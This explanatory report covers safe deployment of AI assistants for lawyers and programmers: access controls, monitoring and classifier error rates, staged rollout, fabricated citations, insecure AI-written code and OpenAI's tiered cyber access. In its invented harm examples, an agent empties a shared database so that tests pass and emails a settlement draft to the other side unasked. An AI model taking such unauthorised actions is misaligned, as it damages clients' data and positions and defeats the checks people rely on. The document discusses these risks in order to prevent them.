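# Deploying AI assistants for lawyers and programmers safely: access controls, monitoring, staged rollout and incident response

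## What is being deployed and who is responsible for it

An AI model's deployment begins when people outside the laboratory get access to it, usually through other software, and start to rely on its output. Law firms and software teams are among the heaviest users, and both buy assistants that run on the same few general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A bad answer from a legal assistant can end up before a judge, and a bad command from a coding assistant can wipe out a company's data. Safe deployment means limiting such harm at release and afterwards, through access controls, monitoring, gradual release and a plan for responding to incidents.

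Most programmers already work with these tools. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly in May to July 2026, and 68% daily. An agent is an AI assistant that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. JetBrains sells programming tools, though it weights its sample to match the world's developers. The 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found a lower figure. According to Libnanews' *Developers*, 65.9% of its 17,464 respondents used coding assistants or agents. Those respondents were volunteers, many of them regulars of the site. The growth in use is clearer than its exact level. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) shows daily use of agents at work rising from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026.

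The best figure for lawyers comes from a professional body, the State Bar of Texas. Its *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of the state's attorneys use AI, up from 30% two years earlier. The bar contacted a random sample of 30,000 and got 1,553 replies, a response rate of about 5% (Legal Newsline, *Survey*). The stated two-point margin of error does not account for the possibility that AI users were more likely to reply. Companies that sell to lawyers report higher use. Relativity's *Most Legal Professionals Say AI Has Not Yet Changed Hiring* (2026), which covers 20 countries, puts it at 80.5%, and LexisNexis' *Scaling up* puts it at 94% among 543 British legal professionals.

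### A working day with each assistant

A litigation associate might ask an assistant connected to her firm's systems whether a customer may cancel a supply contract over one late delivery. The assistant searches a database of court opinions and writes a memo with links to the cases. Among Texas attorneys who use AI, 53% use it for this kind of research, making it the most common use. When a nondisclosure agreement arrives, the assistant opens it from the firm's document store, compares each clause with the firm's playbook (its written list of acceptable and unacceptable terms), enters tracked changes in Word and drafts the cover note in Outlook. It later assembles a chronology from deposition transcripts and drafts a brief, which she edits, signs and files with the court.

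Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026), which announces the company's legal tools, describes connections for every step of the lawyer's day. Most of the output is text that a lawyer can read before it leaves the firm, but some connectors make the assistant an agent like any other. One lets it set up folders in a virtual data room, the online repository where the parties to a merger exchange documents, and invite users into it. Another can control access to a litigation database.

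A programmer opens a coding agent in her repository, the folder that holds a program's source code and its history, and asks it to fix the failing tests, which are small programs that check whether the main one works correctly. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation of one widely used coding agent, the agent may then run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. It uses each result to choose the next step, and a long task can take dozens of steps. At the end, the agent can submit its edits as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the shared code.

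The agent can reach more than the repository. Claude Code can run any command that the developer could run in her terminal, so if her login can reach the company's live customer database, the agent's commands can too, unless a rule stops them. Agents also account for more than 70% of Uber's change requests, by the company's own count. As Libnanews points out, this doesn't mean that AI writes 70% of the code, since one request may change a single line and another a thousand.

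### The chain from model to user

The guide to generative AI from the IARDC, the Illinois regulator of lawyers, gives the example of a lawyer who clicks a button in a PDF program to summarise a document. The program sends the document to a company such as OpenAI, whose model writes the summary. The guide uses this example because the company named on the lawyer's screen is often not the one that processes the client's document. Three parties are involved. The model provider trains a general AI model and offers it to others. The product company builds a legal or coding product on a provider's model. The customer organisation is the law firm, legal department or software team whose staff use the product. One company can be both the provider and the product company, as Anthropic is when it sells Claude Code.

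The lawyer's firm usually has a contract only with the product company. Harvey, which makes an assistant for law firms, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon as AI providers in its *Subprocessor List* (2026). A product's providers can change while a firm is using it. In October 2025 the Illinois guide quoted Thomson Reuters, the legal publisher, as saying that its assistant CoCounsel ran on models from OpenAI and Google. By February 2026, according to Anthropic, Thomson Reuters was demonstrating a CoCounsel rebuilt on Anthropic's software for making agents. The regulator advises lawyers to find out which model a product uses before they license it.

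The model provider sees activity across the most customers but knows the least about the circumstances of each request. It decides when a model goes on sale and to whom, and it can reserve certain models or capabilities for users who meet stated conditions, an arrangement known as an access tier. It can run a request classifier, an automated filter that checks a request or an answer and can block it or send it to a weaker model. It can also look for abuse across thousands of customers, and it can withdraw the model. But a provider that serves a model through someone else's product cannot tell from an isolated paragraph whether the brief is due tomorrow, or whether the lawyer asking is on the right side of the case. Contracts can limit what it sees further. Harvey's *Subprocessor Update FAQs* commit its providers to no human review and to zero data retention (ZDR), under which they do not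 store prompts and answers after processing them. A provider bound in that way can still filter requests as it processes them, but it has no stored records to search for patterns later.

The product company makes most of the design choices. It picks the model, decides which databases and document stores the assistant can reach, and sets what an agent may do without asking. It can add an action classifier, an automated filter that judges an agent's next action before it runs. It also releases new versions and can return users to an old one. The IARDC points out that when a product runs on another company's model, the product company, not the lawyer, controls how long the model provider keeps the data.

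That leaves the customer organisation to control how the assistant is used in daily work. Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry* (2026), a vendor's guide for firms, advises them to set up single sign-on, audit logs and retention periods before any pilot. The firm chooses who gets an account and which systems to connect. Only the firm can require a second lawyer to read every filing, or an engineer to approve every change before it reaches the live system. Many firms have yet to use these powers. Legal Reader's *8am™ 2026 Legal Industry Report* (2026) describes a survey by the legal software company 8am in which 43% of respondents said that their firm had no AI policy and planned none, and 9% said that it had one and enforced it. The answers date from autumn 2025, so the situation may have improved.

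A firm can download an openly available model and run it on its own machines, which the IARDC rates as the highest level of control over data. With fewer companies involved, the firm also takes over the monitoring and filtering, and the company that trained the model cannot see misuse or recall the copy.

### Four kinds of harm

The examples here are invented, one for each kind.

The assistant errs when it tries to do what the user asked but gets it wrong. For example, it might write a research memo that cites a decision no court issued, and an associate might copy the citation into her brief. Anthropic's guide for law firms lists invented citations among the problems that pilot teams find quickly.

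A user misuses the assistant when they intend to cause harm, for example when a contractor with a valid account asks a coding agent to write software that steals passwords.

An agent exceeds its instructions when it takes a step nobody authorised, even if the step looks sensible given the task. For example, an agent told to make the tests pass might empty a shared database because old records were causing the failure.

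If an in-house lawyer pastes a draft merger agreement into a personal chatbot account, she leaks confidential material to a company that has made no commitments to her employer. 8am (2026) found that 69% of legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools for work while 46% of firms had adopted them, which suggests that such accounts are common. Data can also leak because of how a product is built. The IARDC warns that systems shared by many customers carry a greater risk of data passing between those customers.

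The first three kinds are defined by their cause and the fourth by its result, so one event can be of two kinds. An agent that emails a settlement draft to the opposing side without being asked has both exceeded its instructions and leaked confidential information. Keeping both labels helps because the firm has to fix the agent's permissions and repair the client's position.

### Four measures, and how they differ from training

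Access control determines who may use which model or capability, and which files, systems and commands the assistant may use on that person's behalf. Monitoring means checking requests, answers and actions for signs of harm, by software or by people, during use or afterwards. A staged rollout releases the model or product to successively larger groups, with a decision at each stage to continue, hold or withdraw. In incident response, the parties stop the harm once something has gone wrong, find out who was affected, repair what they can and tell those affected.

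| Harm | Access control | Monitoring | Staged rollout | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant errs | Can keep it off risky tasks; cannot make an answer right | Weak unless someone checks answers against the source | Shows common errors while few people depend on them; misses rare and slow ones | Can correct the record; the first error has already happened |
| The user misuses it | Keeps out people who fail the conditions; does not stop a vetted insider | Can catch it, if the activity is visible to someone | Weak: early groups are mostly trusted users | Can close the account; cannot take back what the user already has |
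| The agent exceeds its instructions | Strong: a command without permission does not run | Strong before the action, late after it | Shows frequent overreach; may miss the rare case | Can restore what has a backup |
| Confidential material leaks | Limits what there is to leak | Can spot some leaks; stored logs are a further copy to protect | Limits how many clients a fault exposes | Can contain and notify; cannot make a reader forget |

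Training changes the model's own tendencies, such as whether it refuses certain requests or asks before deleting something. Its great advantage is that these tendencies go wherever the model goes, including onto a firm's private server. But they are not guarantees, and the provider does nearly all the training before the work in question exists. Training cannot teach a model that a particular associate must not see a particular client's file because she used to act for the other side. The firm knows this and can enforce it with a rule in the document store.

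Written instructions to the assistant fall somewhere between training and control, and people easily mistake them for control. Claude Code condenses the earlier conversation in a long session, and Anthropic's documentation warns that detailed instructions from the start may get lost. An instruction such as "Never touch the live database" could therefore be missing from the summary. A login without rights to the live database protects it even if the instruction is lost. Training is still necessary alongside such controls, because a permission rule can block a forbidden command but cannot check whether a permitted paragraph of legal argument is true.

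### Misses and false alarms

Any safeguard that sorts harmful cases from harmless ones makes two kinds of mistake. Its miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. The two rates have different denominators, which matters a lot when harm is rare.

Suppose that a coding agent takes 10,000 actions in a month and that 10 of them are harmful. An action classifier with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1% stops 9 of the 10. It also stops about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Of the 109 or so alerts that reach a human, 9 are real, which is one in twelve, and a reviewer who has waved through eleven false alarms in a row may well wave through the twelfth. (The numbers are made up. Measured error rates vary widely with the task.)

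Making a filter stricter lowers its miss rate but raises its false-alarm rate. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful cases and their misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same cases, the second filter doesn't help. Either way, the second filter can add false alarms, bringing them to nearly 2% of harmless cases if the two filters flag different ones.

The miss rate is harder to learn in real use than the false alarm rate, because users complain about false alarms but nobody reports a miss until the damage shows. Testers therefore normally estimate the miss rate by planting harmful cases, and the estimate holds only as far as those cases resemble real ones. False alarms also fall unevenly across the two professions. Criminal defence lawyers have to discuss how frauds worked, and security engineers have to ask how attacks on their own systems would run. A filter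 can mistake this honest work for misuse.

### How legal and coding errors differ

When an assistant misstates the law, nothing flags the error, and the memo or brief still reads well. The first person with a strong motive to check every citation may be opposing counsel, weeks after the brief is filed, when the error is already on the court's record under the lawyer's name. Faults in contracts can stay hidden longer, because a contract can't be tested by running it like a program, and a badly drafted termination clause does no harm until somebody tries to terminate.

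Developers can run code and get test results within minutes, colleagues read the pull request, and the repository's history keeps every earlier version. Claude Code also takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo the edit. Programmers seem to trust AI tools mostly where they can check the work. According to Libnanews, almost half of respondents to the 2026 Stack Overflow survey trusted AI where they could easily verify its work, and 6.6% trusted it with important decisions. Checking takes time, though. In JetBrains' full 2026 report, as summarised in IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), 58% of developers said they spent more time reviewing AI output.

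According to Anthropic's documentation, snapshots cover files but not actions on databases, outside services or live deployments, where a coding error takes effect as soon as the command runs. Tests also miss problems nobody thought to test for, so a security hole can remain in working code for years, much as a bad clause can remain in a contract. Now that legal assistants can take actions, their errors can also cause immediate harm. If one invites the wrong bidder into a data room, the harm occurs as soon as the bidder opens a file.

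The contrast is one of degree, but it changes when a safeguard has to work. For a coding agent, that is mostly just before a command runs, when a machine can do the checking. For a legal assistant, it is before the document leaves the firm, and a lawyer does the checking by reading the cited case. The contrast also affects what a trial period can reveal. A software team may see most of a new agent's ordinary faults in the first two weeks, whereas a firm can finish a two-month pilot before any judge has read anything the assistant wrote.

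## Sorting legal and coding tasks by the harm they can do

Before giving anyone an account, a law firm or software team can use this difference in timing to decide which work an assistant may do. People who know the work list the tasks, rate how much harm an error in each could do, and classify each task as free use, use with checking, or not permitted.

Each entry on the list should include where the output goes. "Legal research" is too broad, because a lawyer getting a first idea of an unfamiliar field runs a different risk from one writing a brief, even if both type the same question. "Write a script" is also too broad, because the script could run once on a developer's laptop or every night on customers' records.

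Each task then gets three ratings. Severity is the worst harm a plausible error could do. It is low if the error takes an hour to fix, medium if it costs money or weakens a client's position, and high if it could lose a case or expose many people's data. Reversibility is whether the organisation could get back to where it was, and how much money and effort that would take. Time to notice is how long an error would go unnoticed during ordinary work if nobody were looking for it. These ratings depend on the task and change slowly, while the assistant's error rate depends on the tool and can change with every new model. The error rate should therefore determine how thorough a check must be, and only rarely whether the task needs one.

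Lawyers and programmers can use the assistant without a check on tasks where an error would do little harm and be easy to undo. The organisation should forbid a task if a severe error could take effect before anyone could stop it and nobody could reliably undo it. Every other task needs a check before the output takes effect, and the check has to rely on something other than the assistant's own account of its work. If checking takes longer than doing the task by hand, there is no reason to use the assistant.

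The ratings below are judgments for an ordinary firm or team. A criminal defence practice or a hospital's software department would raise several of them.

| Task | Severity | Can it be undone? | When an error would show | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law: suggest questions for a practice interview with a witness | Low | Yes | At once | Free use |
| Law: summarise 200 leases to find the unusual ones | Medium | Until the client acts on the summary | Months later, if at all | Checking: a lawyer reads a random sample and every high-value lease |
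| Law: mark up a nondisclosure agreement | Medium | Hard after signature | Months or years later | Checking: a lawyer reads the whole document against the playbook |
| Law: write a research memo for a colleague | Medium | Until someone relies on it | Days or weeks later | Checking: the person who commissioned it opens every case cited |
| Law: draft a brief for filing | High | Partly; the first version stays on the court's record | Weeks later, through opposing counsel or the judge | Checking: the signing lawyer reads every authority and compares every quotation |
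| Law: send a settlement offer or file a document with no lawyer's approval | High | No | After it has taken effect | Not permitted |
| Code: explain an unfamiliar part of a program | Low | Yes | Minutes or hours later | Free use |
| Code: build a throwaway prototype on invented data | Low | Yes | Minutes later | Free use |
| Code: add a feature to an internal tool | Medium | Yes, from the repository's history | Days later | Checking: automated tests and a colleague's review |
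| Code: write login or payment code | High | The code, yes; stolen data, no | Months or years later | Checking: a security scan and a reviewer trained in security |
| Code: change the structure of a live database | High | Only from a backup | Minutes or days later | Checking: a rehearsal on a copy, after which a person runs the change |
| Code: work unattended with rights to delete live data | High | Perhaps not | After the data has gone | Not permitted |

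Login code is easy to misrate because a developer can restore the earlier version in a minute, but that doesn't bring back customer records that were copied while a flaw was live. A research memo can do more harm once a colleague pastes a paragraph of it into a brief, so the firm has to check the brief even if someone has already checked the memo.

### Fabricated citations in court

The high rating for briefs is based on a long public record. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court cases in which generative AI produced fake citations or other invented material, known as hallucinations. He had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of suspected and confirmed British cases, which reached 100 in October, as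 Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

New cases are becoming less frequent. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. The last figure covers little more than half a quarter, and some decisions probably reach him late, but the count fell by nearly a fifth from the first quarter to the third. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline.

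Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only when a court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, with some exceptions for unconfirmed AI use. It therefore omits fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge handled without writing about them.

Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that the company LawDistrict classified 3,609 errors from such filings. Of these, 53% were citations to cases that do not exist, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% attributed to judges words they did not say. A search in a court database exposes a nonexistent case in seconds, but somebody has to read the opinion to find a misdescribed one.

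### Error rates of legal research tools

Legal research products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search a library of real sources and write their answers from what they find. This should make them less likely to invent information. The study lawyers cite most on this, by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, appeared in a journal in 2025 but covers tools from 2024 or earlier, since the American Bar Association cited it in July 2024. The team put questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and to GPT-4, and reviewed the answers by hand. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that 17% of answers from Lexis+ AI contained hallucinations, compared with 33% from Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and 43% from GPT-4. According to Mondaq's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance On AI Use*, the errors included real cases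 cited for points they do not discuss, and rejected arguments presented as the court's holding.

Those percentages are out of date, but research systems of this kind still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals decision, as an example.

Newer independent tests compare the tools with lawyers. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI put 200 legal research questions to three legal products, ChatGPT and experienced lawyers from one firm. Oregon State Bar's *Beyond the Hype* reports that accuracy made up half of each score and the authority of the answer a further 40%. In an earlier Vals test covering seven kinds of legal work, Harvey's assistant matched or beat the lawyers in five of the six it entered. These results help a firm choose a product, but a firm cannot tell from a blended score how many answers contain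 a false citation, so the scores cannot be compared with the Stanford percentages to measure progress.

Tests on academic references suggest that models have improved. Researchers gave 20 models, released between mid-2024 and late 2026, prompts that had exposed 50 known failings in earlier systems. The newer models almost never invented academic references, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which cites a report in *Nature*. The analysis appeared in a blog post without peer review and covered scholarly references, not court decisions, but it is consistent with Charlotin's explanation for the falling number of cases.

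The choice of tool still matters. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested consumer chatbots on Indian contract law and measured how often they gave wrong answers with high confidence. The rate was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. Meta AI often applied rules that an amendment had since replaced, yet its average self-rated confidence was 9.1 out of 10. An associate who picks her own chatbot, as many do, may end up with the best or the worst of these, and the confidence of its answers won't help her tell which.

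All these results go out of date quickly. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a survey of research on legal AI, concludes that evaluations appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that each evaluation covers particular tools on particular tasks at one point in time. A firm that wants a current error rate for its own product will usually have to measure it.

### What trials of people working with AI found

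The quality of what a firm sends out after a person has worked on it matters more than the tool's error rate. Controlled trials test this directly, but nearly all of them have used law students, who have less experience to help them catch errors and less at stake if they miss one.

The earliest randomised trial, reported in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that giving students GPT-4 made them much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and unevenly. Later models did better. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared a RAG tool called Vincent AI, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and no AI across six realistic assignments, and measured productivity gains of 50% to 130% in five of them.

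The 127 students each did two assignments under each condition, or about 250 in total with each tool. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), which reports the draft version of the trial, counts 3 hallucinations in the work done with Vincent AI (roughly one per 85 assignments) and 11 in the work done with o1-preview (roughly one per 23). Quality improved in four assignments, mostly litigation work, but not in the one contract task, drafting a nondisclosure agreement. The evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed. Students with AI wrote clearer and better organised documents, which may also make errors harder to spot.

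In a University of Minnesota trial, about 100 students wrote a memo summarising a packet of legal materials, answered closed-book questions about it, wrote a second memo applying the law to a client's problem, and then revised the second memo. Half used AI for the first memo, and everyone used it for the final revision. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that AI improved the first memo by 50% to 70%, and that the students who had used it later did better on the client's problem, when nobody had AI. In the final revision, students with weak drafts improved them, but some with strong drafts made theirs worse. A firm could reasonably let associates use the assistant freely to understand a set of materials, but require them to compare versions when it rewrites a finished argument.

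The most detailed evidence on checking comes from a task where a reader can compare each answer with a document. When a defendant in a debt case never responds, the creditor asks the court for a default judgment, and court staff in Los Angeles spend about four minutes checking that the paperwork meets the law. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that recommends an answer for each legal requirement and shows the passage it relied on, after software has confirmed that the passage exists in the file. In the study, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case, and some of them had the assistant.

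Students with the assistant judged the average requirement 6.0% more accurately (about 94% correct against 88%) and 25.9% faster. They caught 17 of 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for too much money, while students without the assistant caught 11. For defects that should have ended the case, the figures were 9 of 11 and 8 of 11. The assisted students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on questions that students working alone got right. Their results still compare well with real practice. Of 92 requests for judgment that the team audited, six had a defect serious enough for rejection, and the court had rejected none of them on those grounds.

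Tasks are better suited to an assistant when the evidence appears beside the answer. An assistant can write the lease summaries in the table if it shows the clause behind each entry. Without the clauses, the lawyer must either trust the assistant or reread the leases.

### Security flaws in AI-written code

For code, the nearest equivalent of a misdescribed case is a security flaw in a program that otherwise works. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) collects recent measurements. Wessling found that 45% of code samples from AI models failed security tests, and that newer and larger models did no better. Schreiber and Tippe examined 7,703 files in public repositories that carried signs of AI authorship. In Python, which fared worst, 12.1% of the files contained at least one known type of weakness.

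Wessling's figure covers samples put through security tests, whereas Schreiber and Tippe's covers files that developers had chosen to publish, perhaps after correcting them. Neither measures how people would have done on the same work. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI-written code often had more high-risk flaws than human code, but notes that nobody has yet made that comparison for security fixes.

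The same study found a small group of flaws recurring in changes that AI agents had proposed specifically to improve security. These included injection, where a program treats a user's text as a command, and path traversal, where a request can reach files outside its permitted folder. Ordinary tests seldom reveal either flaw because they mostly use normal input.

Human review does not reliably fill the gap. The people who maintain these projects often judged AI contributions by the completeness of their tests and the quality of the code, and a change can score well on both and still be insecure. *Securing AI-Generated Code* also summarises work by Ji and colleagues, who found that developers skip critical review of AI output and rate it as more secure than human code despite evidence to the contrary. These findings don't measure the share of flaws that reviewers miss. To learn that, a team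 would have to plant known flaws in a test copy and count how many its reviewers catch. Until then, it should treat passing tests only as evidence that the code works, and require a separate security check for anything that handles logins, payments or input from strangers.

### What professional rules already require

Lawyers' duty to check their filings predates AI. Under Rule 11 of the US federal civil rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments or that she has a serious case for changing the law. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel applied that rule to two lawyers whose brief relied on cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Castel sanctioned the two for failing to check the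 cases and for standing by them after the court had questioned whether they existed, but he did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools.

In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national body for US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on how existing ethics rules apply to generative AI. The duty of competence requires lawyers to understand reasonably well what a tool can and cannot do. The duty of supervision requires the lawyers who run a firm to set clear AI policies and see that staff follow them. The ABA advises that how much lawyers check a tool's output should depend on the tool and the task. ABA opinions are advisory, but state bars borrow from them.

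The ABA opinion accepts that a tool designed for legal work "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's own experience with it gives her reason to rely on it. National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) calls this wrong, because products change constantly and last week's experience may not describe today's tool. The ABA's position has some merit, since lawyers have limited time and should spend most of it where an error would do the most harm. But personal experience is also a weak measure of rare errors. If a tool invents a citation in one answer out of a hundred, a lawyer who has used it 50 times has about a 60% chance of never having seen it happen.

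The same arithmetic applies to the ABA's example of contract review, in which a lawyer tests the tool on some of the contracts and, if the summaries prove accurate, may not need to read the rest. If the tool misreads 3% of leases, a random sample of 30 will include no misread leases about 40% of the time, and the tool will misread about six in a set of 200. That may be acceptable for a first sort, but it is harder to defend if one of the six contains the clause that decides whether the client should buy the building. The critics would allow sampling for limited first-pass review if the test is recent and uses the actual tool and document set.

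State rules are getting stricter. Under California's 2026 guidance, which also covers agents, no court paper should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified. Alabama's bar considers it a breach of the duty of competence to use a tool without basic due diligence on how it can fail (National Law Review, *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers*, 2026). New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, include one on diligence and verification. Programmers mostly have no licensing body with a comparable rule, so a software team that wants a duty to check has to write its own.

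### Whether lawyers check in practice

Three years after *Mata*, lawyers still file invented cases. The Alabama Supreme Court dismissed an appeal in 2026 and imposed more than $17,000 in sanctions over a brief that relied on them, according to National Law Review's *Alabama's New AI Ethical Guidance and Its Impact on Legal Departments* (2026). In June, Masnick (2026) reported that lawyers for an American advocacy group, after being caught, filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

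The total is small compared with the amount of litigation. LawDistrict found that 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves, who have no bar licence to lose. If that share held in the first half of 2026, when Charlotin's database recorded 574 US cases, lawyers accounted for roughly 230 of them, while American state courts alone receive about 15 million civil cases a year. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. However, the count does not show whether lawyers check their tools' output, because a lawyer who never checks but uses a good tool will rarely appear in it.

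If Charlotin is right that better tools explain the recent fall, the fall is weak evidence about lawyers' habits. John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had encountered fabricated citations several times scored 4.2 out of 5 for checking, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. Because the survey was taken only once, it can't show whether encountering fabrications led students to check more or careful students found more fabrications. But if people learn to check mainly by encountering fabrications, lawyers will check less as tools produce fewer of them, and will more easily miss the misdescribed cases that remain.

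Sanctions are an uneven deterrent. LawDistrict found that similar errors could bring anything from a warning to a suspension. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite fabrications because they are right on the merits.

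In a survey of 72 lawyers who use AI, reported in LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), 35% said easier verification would do the most to increase their use, while 21% said better accuracy would. Only 6% insisted on complete accuracy before using a tool. Telling these lawyers to "verify everything" leaves them to do the tedious checking unaided and creates no record of whether they did it.

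A firm can make the duty more effective by turning it into a required step. Software can first look up every citation in a court database and flag any that do not exist. The signing lawyer then opens each remaining case, reads the passage that the brief relies on, and initials it in a list that stays with the file. Reviewers have limited time for this, which is a good reason to keep the group of tasks that need it small and let low-risk work through without it. Few firms enforce an AI policy, according to 8am's survey. At firms that don't, whether anyone reads the cases still depends on the individual lawyer and how close the deadline is.

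## Deciding who gets which capabilities

A signed list of checked cases catches honest mistakes, but it doesn't stop a user who wants to cause harm. A model that can find security holes in a program helps both the programmer who maintains it and an attacker who wants to break in. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the first step towards a repair or an attack. Model providers therefore restrict some capabilities, either by finding out who the user is or by filtering requests.

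### Checking the person and checking the request

Each way of checking a user establishes something different. An identity check, typically a photo of a government ID, shows that the account belongs to a real, traceable person, but not what she intends to do. Proof of profession, such as an entry in a bar's register, shows that she has a plausible reason to ask about sensitive subjects. Vetting her organisation shows that an employer is responsible for her and can discipline her. Contract terms prove nothing about her in advance, but they set out which uses the provider allows and give it grounds to close the account later.

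A request classifier works without any of this information. It scores how likely a request is to involve a forbidden subject, and if the score exceeds a set limit, the system blocks the request or hands it to a weaker model. This handover, known as fallback, makes false alarms less disruptive because honest users still get an answer, though usually a worse one.

Providers vet a user once and rely on the result for months, so vetting can miss a contractor who later decides to steal something. A classifier checks every request, but the text of a request rarely shows whether the user has permission to test the server she names. Providers therefore run classifiers on everyone's requests and loosen them for verified users.

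### OpenAI's tiers in 2026

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It warned that its automated filters for suspicious cyber activity might get in the way of developers and security staff. Individuals could reduce that friction by verifying their identity, and teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. Everyone still had to follow the usage policies, which ban stealing data, deploying malware and testing systems without authorisation.

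In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced tiers above the identity check. The highest gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI wanted thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in the programme, but at first it gave the new model only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Individuals verified themselves with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed, according to Willison (2026). Businesses applied through their OpenAI account representative, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026). OpenAI also warned that it might limit zero data retention for permissive models, especially for customers who reached them through another company's platform,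 where it knows less about who is using the model and why.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows how the access levels differed in practice. The default GPT-5.5 refused to build a working demonstration of a published flaw, but the version for verified defenders built one. That version refused a request to run the demonstration against a live server, whereas GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the attack. OpenAI said that the Cyber model was mainly more permissive, not more skilled. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to sign in by a method that resists phishing (fake login pages that steal passwords). Organisations could instead attest that their own single sign-on did so.

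In August the programme became part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of cybersecurity products, with two tiers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue offered general models without the system-level cyber filters, for work such as code review, malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red added specialised models, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber, for authorised attacks that test a system's defences. Both tiers required identity verification, account security, monitoring, usage limits and legal attestations. From 1 September, individual members also needed a physical security key.

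In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, an internal rulebook. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, so checking a user can lead to tighter restrictions as well as looser ones.

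GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November, also rated Critical. NDTV reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws, which Mozilla classified as high severity. OpenAI gave it to selected Red customers first and promised it to the others within weeks, while opening the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to all of them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (2026) lists the added safeguards, which include stricter identity and account checks, more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behaviour, and more monitoring for rule-breaking. OpenAI's help page at the end of November also required requests for the model to come from approved network addresses. The same page showed how the tiers then applied to each model:

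| Model | No Daybreak approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
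| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

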